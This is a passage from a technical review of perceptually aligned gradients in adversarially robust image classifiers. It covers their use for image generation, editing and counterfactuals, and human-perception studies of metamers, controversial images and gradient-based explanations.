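*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) removed that need by combining adversarial training with an energy-based objective. The paper defines the energy of an image and caption as the negative of their cosine similarity. During training, the network starts from noise and follows its own gradient to make an image for each caption. It then learns to give low energy to real, matching images and high energy to the images it generated. A second objective, the same adversarial training as in CLIPAG, prevents tiny changes to a good image from making it match its caption poorly.

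| Network | Random views | FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | No | 82.0 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 47.6 |
| Energy-based CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | No | 26.7 |
| Energy-based CLIP, ConvNeXt-XXL | No | 23.4 |

The models in the first three rows share the same architecture and training set-up, so the energy objective accounts for most of the difference between them. On a test of whether images combine the requested colours, shapes and positions correctly, the largest version averaged 0.400, against 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2. It was better at giving objects the right textures (0.613 against 0.492) but worse at placing objects relative to one another (0.084 against 0.134).

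Ordinary CLIP is a poor guide because a small adversarial attack can give pure noise a high match score with a caption. With a budget of only 2/255, Ganz and Elad raised the average score for noise from 0.203 to 0.304, about the same as for properly edited photographs (0.303). With a small energy-based CLIP, the same attack raised the score for noise only from 0.091 to 0.096, well below the 0.202 for edited photographs.

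The energy-based network can also steer a diffusion model that has never seen captions. At each of 25 steps, the diffusion model estimates the finished image x̂₀, and the gradient changes that estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 + s\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\cos\left(f_{\text{image}}(\hat{x}_0),\; f_{\text{text}}(\text{caption})\right)$$

The gradient is taken at an estimate of the clean image instead of at the noisy one, so the same network can be used at every noise level. The displayed images follow their captions, but Ganz and Elad give no scores for this use.

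### Moving and reshaping objects with masks

*MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) starts from one photograph, a black-and-white mask that marks an object in it, and a second mask that shows the shape or position the object should have. The output keeps the photograph's content, but the object has moved, has changed shape or appears more than once.

The new image starts as random noise, and gradients from three networks shape it together:

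- A robust ResNet-50 keeps the content, by pushing the image towards the original's class and towards similar average activations inside the network.
- A small network, trained to predict the first mask from the original photograph, pushes the object into the shape of the second mask.
- A discriminator compares patches of 21 × 21 pixels with those of the original and keeps the textures similar.

The classifier in MAGIC is only slightly robust. It was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, whereas Santurkar and colleagues used 3. Spread evenly over an image, a budget of 0.05 changes each pixel value by about a thirtieth of a grey level. Rouhsedaghat and colleagues chose this classifier because it keeps the accuracy of a standard one, while its gradients already follow the object's structure. They found that strongly robust classifiers tended to lose fine edges and details, which is consistent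 with the weak high-frequency gradients of such networks.

In a survey of more than 100 people, participants rated MAGIC's images favourably against those from earlier methods. This supports the system as a whole, but the survey cannot isolate the effect of weak robustness because the earlier methods differ from MAGIC in more than the classifier.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows the smallest visible change that would alter a classifier's decision, such as what would have to be different about a face for the classifier to call it "smiling". The usual way to find one is to minimise

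$$r(x^*, x) + \lambda\,L(x, y')$$

where x* is the original image, y′ the desired class and r a measure of distance. An adversarial example solves the same problem. What separates the two is whether a person can see and understand the change, so the choice of distance is crucial.

Translating a photograph with the ordinary generation loop gives a counterfactual for a robust classifier, but most classifiers people want to explain are not robust. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* therefore takes the class gradient from the standard classifier being explained and the distance from a robust network. The images come from StyleGAN, a generator g that turns an internal code z into a picture.

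The method looks for a whole path of codes z₀ to z_T, from the original image to the counterfactual, that minimises

$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\|^2$$

where h_k are the activations of the robust network at layer k, and the weights w_k stop large layers from dominating. Squaring the differences favours gradual change. With ten steps, covering a given distance in one sudden jump costs ten times as much as covering it in ten equal steps.

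The path first runs from the original to a real image of the target class, and the method smooths it while keeping both ends fixed. The method then lets the far end move and adds the standard classifier's loss. From time to time, it moves the end of the path to the point closest to the original that already has the new label, which brings the counterfactual closer to the original.

The paper reports better results on three image datasets than earlier methods that search a generator's codes. It attributes this to the robust distance, which it says penalises brittle directions. But the formula does not penalise a change that the robust network ignores. An invisible change that flipped the standard classifier's label would therefore receive almost no penalty, making it the ideal solution. StyleGAN's limited range of images and the use of a real example of the target class as the starting point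 probably prevent this. The robust distance is better suited to keeping each step visually small, since images with similar robust activations tend to look similar.

### Classifier-free guidance and practical use

Ho and Salimans proposed an alternative to classifier guidance in 2021 that needs no classifier. Classifier-free guidance uses a diffusion network that can estimate the score both with and without a class label or caption, and exaggerates the difference:

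$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y) + w\big[\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y) - \nabla\log p(x_t)\big]$$

The constant w sets the strength. The bracket equals ∇log p(y | x_t), the gradient that a guiding classifier supplies and that Ganz and colleagues used as a training target. A good diffusion model therefore already contains a meaningful class gradient, without adversarial training or a second network.

Kawar and colleagues argue that a separate classifier is still more flexible. It can add new classes without retraining the diffusion model, and it can put two classes into one image by adding their gradients. They offer no measured comparison with classifier-free guidance, so it is unclear how much image quality is lost in exchange for this flexibility.

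Classifier-free guidance is now the usual way to make text-to-image diffusion models follow a prompt, and none of the robust methods appears to be in wide use. Their published gains were measured on research models and are small where the generator was already good. BIGRoC's best FID at 256 × 256 pixels, 3.63, is much worse than the 1.0 to 1.2 that Yang and colleagues measured for leading generators in 2026, and Ganz and Elad did not test BIGRoC on generators of that quality.

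Robust gradients may still be useful where classifier-free guidance does not apply. BIGRoC can refine an image from a generator that only the company running it can modify. Counterfactual images also need a specific classifier, because they are meant to explain that classifier's decision.

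## Do the gradients match human perception?

Calling these gradients "perceptually aligned" makes a claim about human perception, but most of the evidence consists of images that researchers and their readers judged by eye. People who know the target class are easily persuaded that an image resembles it. Several groups have since shown such images to people and asked them to name what they saw. Their answers usually match a robust network's classification when the image is a photograph moderately changed using the network, but often differ when the image was designed to expose a mismatch.

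### Changing what people see in a photograph

For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then picked one of the nine Restricted ImageNet labels, such as "dog", "crab" or "insect". Each session had 100 test images, along with unaltered photographs and plain circles and triangles. The researchers used errors on the shapes to estimate how often each person clicked at random, and corrected the results for it.

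The test images came from running PGD on four ResNet-50s, one with standard training and three with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The main budget for generating images was an ℓ2 distance of 30, which is an RMS change of about 20 grey levels per colour value. A change of that size is visible, but random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising a photograph. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance.

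With the network trained at a budget of 3, untargeted changes of size 30 led people away from the original category in about 90% of their answers. Targeted changes led them to the chosen category about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The standard network's changes had almost no effect. Moving a photograph the same distance towards a real photograph of the target class did not work either, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

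People were still less sensitive than networks. The change had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network of the same type. Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect is not just a result of brief viewing.

The network trained with a budget of 3 needed the smallest changes to steer people's answers, followed closely by the one trained with a budget of 10. The network trained with a budget of 1 did worse than blending in a real photograph. This fits the peak at intermediate robustness that Srinivas and colleagues measured with LPIPS, and suggests that very weak adversarial training is less useful than it appears from the displayed pictures. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks also steered people much less effectively than those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

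The method also worked with seeds other than ImageNet photographs. People chose the target 55% of the time when the seeds were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the seeds were uniform noise. However, Gaziv and colleagues say that the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some classes. People had to pick one of nine labels, and noise contains no other object, so a faint resemblance to a dog could be enough for them to choose "dog". The percentages therefore measure how often the target label seemed to fit best rather than how good the pictures were.

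### Making images easier to recognise

If the gradient points towards what people use to recognise a class, changing an image along it towards the *correct* class should help them recognise the image. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this with 16 kinds of animal. They changed images to raise a robust ResNet-50's score for the correct class, and people's accuracy rose steadily with the generation budget (the limit on how much an image could change), which went up to 20 in the examples they show. Three ordinary enhancement methods, which adjust properties like lighting and contrast, changed the images more (by 26, 43 and 106 on average) without improving accuracy.

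The class score also predicted which unaltered photographs people would classify correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the score was higher for the correct one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The function g(x) that can be added to every class score could in principle make this number meaningless, but it evidently did not in this trained network.

Talbot and colleagues then used the network to help beginners learn to tell apart four species of moth, types of skin lesion, or harmless and precancerous colon tissue. One group started with easy, strongly enhanced images and moved on to harder, less enhanced ones, while a control group saw random, unaltered images. The final test used unaltered images for everyone.

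The first group's accuracy beat chance by 33–72% more than the control group's did. (If chance is 25% and the control group scores 55%, a gain of 33% means a score of about 65%.) Training also took 20–23% less time. In images of one moth species, the gradient had enlarged the distinctive wing spots. The gains in accuracy and speed came from both choosing and enhancing the images, so they don't show how much the gradients contributed. But people applied what they had learned from altered images to real ones, which would be unlikely if the changes only looked convincing.

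### What a network ignores

These experiments test which changes a network responds to, but a network and a person can respond to the same changes and still ignore different ones. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which changes networks ignore by using model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph.

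To make one, they start from white noise and use gradient descent to match the photograph's activations at a chosen stage of the network. They set no distance limit and add no penalty to make the result look natural. They keep the image only if its activations match the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of images match each other, and the network gives it the photograph's label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the object too.

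Engstrom and colleagues had run a very similar search in 2019 and judged the results by eye. Feather and colleagues asked people to choose among 16 categories, with about 20 participants in each experiment. For ten standard networks, people were worse at recognising metamers from each later stage and were near chance at the last stages, although the networks recognised the metamers as easily as the photographs.

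Adversarial training made metamers clearly more recognisable for all five networks that received it, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Still, the robust networks' late-stage metamers were less recognisable than photographs, and the 16-way choice overstates how recognisable they were, because people can often guess the category of a badly distorted image.

Starting from noise makes this a hard test. If the last representation were a linear function computing 2,048 numbers from 150,528 pixel values, gradient descent could change the noise in at most 2,048 independent directions, leaving 98.6% of it untouched. In a deep network, the relevant directions shift as the image changes, so gradient descent can remove more of the noise. Gaziv and colleagues' images usually start from a photograph, which avoids the problem because anything that doesn't affect the network's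 representation stays as it was in the photograph.

The metamer results are also relevant to two explanations given earlier. Robust gradients are smoother than standard ones, so Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet. Its metamers became more recognisable, but remained less so than those of an adversarially trained network, so smoothness is only part of the explanation. Training on images with repainted textures, which Geirhos and colleagues had used to increase shape bias, did not make metamers easier to recognise.

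### More robust does not mean more human

Across 26 visual networks, robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with the recognisability of last-stage metamers. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at its intermediate stages. That network filters out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, while the other begins with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex.

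Robustness and the metamer test make opposite demands:

- **Robustness:** if people cannot tell an image from a photograph, the network must give it the photograph's label.
- **The metamer test:** if the network cannot tell an image from a photograph, people must give it the photograph's label.

A network that gives every image the same label and the same activations meets the first demand but fails the second. A network that copies its input passes the metamer test, because only the original photograph produces matching activations, but it can't recognise anything. Failing the metamer test therefore rules out a network as a model of human vision, but passing it is only weak evidence that the network is a good model.

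Other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's metamers, and how well people recognised a metamer correlated closely with how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network. Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, so adversarial training seems to remove some of these specific invariances.

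### Pitting robust networks against each other

If each robust network has its own peculiarities, searching for images on which two of them disagree should reveal those peculiarities. Reznik and colleagues ran such a search on four ImageNet networks. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had earlier used gradients to search the pixels directly, and when both networks were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the resulting images. Reznik and colleagues instead searched the inputs of BigGAN so that the images would contain object-like shapes.

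Each image depends on 130 numbers, of which 128 are BigGAN's random input and two set the mixture of two classes. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 22 candidates at a time, keeps no gradients, and adjusts its next proposals to lower

$$-\log p_1(A\mid x) - \log p_2(B\mid x)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The sum is low only if one network is confident of class A and the other of class B. Eight classes gave 56 ordered pairs. For each of them and each of the six pairs of networks, the three most divisive images went into the experiment.

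Ten people judged each image. The majority answer of the other nine matched a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time, while each network's answer matched it about half the time. Ambiguity in the images therefore doesn't fully explain the networks' lower agreement with people. Even when all ten people agreed, the four networks matched them only 45.3–54.5% of the time.

The four networks' overall percentages have to average 50%, as explained earlier, but individual networks could have scored far from it. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, with a realistic amount of disagreement. That network scored 85.5–87.9%, so the other three would have averaged about 38%. With the real participants, none of the four networks stood out in this way.

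The same networks agreed with people more often, 64.6–72.0% of the time, on images made to target the other three. Part of the mismatch is therefore specific to the targeted network. The rest seems more general, since the 17 robust networks not used to make the images also agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Those 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. Neither their size nor their accuracy, with or without an attack, correlated significantly with how well they agreed with people.

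All of these networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues found that ℓ2 training worked better for steering people's answers. Networks like the ℓ2-trained ones in the generation experiments might therefore do somewhat better on this test, but nobody has yet run it on them.

### The dimension of a class region

Networks can also be compared with people by how many kinds of image they classify as, say, a cat. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* studies the set of images that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9. To sample the set, it starts from random noise, adjusts the image to increase the log-probability of the class, and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

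The samples vary by different amounts in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, their effective number is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give d = 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give only 1.4. The results were:

| Images | Total dimensions | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
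| CIFAR-10, standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet, photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

A random image is, on average, closer to a region with more dimensions. Its squared distance to a large flat region of dimension d averages about (D − d)/6, where D is the total number of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the distance is about 23 for d = 20 and 1.4 for d = 3,060. Distances measured on 18 CIFAR-10 networks followed the same trend.

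Few of the samples were recognisable. A network with 43% robust accuracy had effective dimensions of roughly 1,400 to 3,000, and its samples were unrecognisable in all ten classes. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with dimensions of 140, 133 and 80. These judgements were again made by eye.

The measurement has some weaknesses. An image that needs only a tiny change to pass the 0.9 threshold is still almost pure noise, so it keeps the high dimension of noise. Short distances and high dimensions are therefore partly the same observation. The threshold is also unusually strict for robust networks, which are less confident than standard ones, so their regions leave out many real photographs. The seed comparisons by Mirza and colleagues also suggest that stopping a run from noise at the first success is close to the worst way to generate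 a picture. Still, those noisy images are in the region, even though no person would call them cats.

### Right near photographs, wrong elsewhere

Reznik and colleagues argue that the mismatch arises because adversarial training doesn't specify where class boundaries should be for perturbations larger than those used in training.

The two-pixel example can illustrate this. Put one photograph of each class at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and set the training budget to 0.5. Suppose that a person divides the classes by the sign of x₁, while the network uses the sign of

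$$f(x) = x_1 - h(x_2), \qquad h(x_2) = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$

No attack within the budget can raise x₂ above 0.5, so h is 0 for every attacked image, and the network agrees with the person on all of them. At both photographs the network's gradient is (1, 0), which points exactly from one class to the other, and following it turns one photograph into the other without error. But at (1, 3), h is 2.5 and f is −1.5, so the network and the person give different answers.

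A classifier can therefore have a perfect gradient map, be perfectly robust and generate images successfully, yet still have a boundary that is wrong elsewhere. Real networks are somewhat less arbitrary. When Gaziv and colleagues changed photographs by ten times the perturbation budget used in training, people's judgements mostly still followed the network's, so robust networks must generalise in a partly human way.

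The results also depend on the kind of search. The generation loop searches for an image that one network classifies as intended, and people often classify it the same way. A controversial image is chosen because at least one network must be wrong about it. Frequent success in generation is weak evidence of how a network handles such worst cases, just as high accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of how it handles adversarial attacks.

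### Between classifying and modelling images

Since a classification objective leaves distant images unconstrained, Reznik and colleagues suggest that also modelling which images are probable might give more human boundaries. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varies the balance between the two goals in joint energy-based models, without any adversarial training. The training maximises

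$$\alpha\, r \log p(x) + (1-\alpha)\log p(y\mid x)$$

averaged over the training images. The factor r rescales the first term so that both have gradients of similar size. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns to model images. The study trained 11 versions with the same architecture and compared them with existing data from people:

| Comparison with people | Best α |
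|---|---|
| Which parts of an image matter for recognising the object | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which of two distorted patches is closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Which distorted photographs people misclassify | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape or texture, when they conflict | 0.5–0.6 |
| How much people disagree about a label | 0.8 |

The best value of α was never at either end of the range. This is not very surprising at α = 1, because a network that never sees labels can hardly match people at classification, which most of these tests involve. The clearest case is shape bias, which rose steadily with α, though the study leaves α = 1 out of one analysis because the scores there are unreliable. It is more informative that adding some image modelling to a pure classifier helped on all six tests.

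The best mixed networks reached a shape bias of nearly 70%, about the same as Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 but far below people's. The tests also measure different things, and the best α ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single setting is the most human-like.

One experiment tested gradients directly by using Langevin steps to move images with conflicting shape and texture towards lower energy E(x). Networks with α at 0.3 or above then classified the images by shape more often, but the steps had almost no effect when α = 0. The gradient of a network that models images therefore favours shape over texture, though in the ImageNet versions the gradient is taken with respect to an autoencoder's compressed codes rather than pixels.

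### Gradients as explanations

People also use gradient maps to explain decisions, for example to check whether a medical network relied on the right part of a scan. A map can look sensible without describing the network correctly. Some popular methods produce cleaner maps than the raw gradient but give nearly the same map after the network's weights have been randomised, so those maps cannot be describing what the network learned.

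Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They ranked the pixels of every image by gradient size, then made two datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels (for example, the top 10%) and one with only the same share of bottom-ranked pixels. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy for the bottom-ranked pixels from the accuracy for the top-ranked pixels. A positive difference supports the assumption, and a random ranking gives a difference of zero on average.

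They ran the test on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Standard networks sometimes failed badly, with the supposedly unimportant pixels giving higher accuracy than the important ones. Robust networks, trained with either norm, passed fairly consistently.

The test can mislead because the new network may use information that the original one ignored, or may infer the class from the pattern of deleted pixels. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square with two diagonals. The standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, much as in the test with the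 letter "A" by Srinivas and colleagues.

Hidden patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues found cannot explain the standard networks' result, because the square is the same for every class. Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage. The digit appears in each position in half of the images, so the network has to be sensitive to both positions, and its gradient shows this even where there is no digit. They prove this for very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the dataset.

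The standard gradient correctly shows that drawing a stroke over the square would change the score. But someone who asks why the network chose a label wants to know which part of this image led to the choice. On these images, adversarial training made the gradient highlight that part. This evidence is only about location. A map that covers the whole digit doesn't show whether the network relied on the digit's shape or on the thickness of its strokes.
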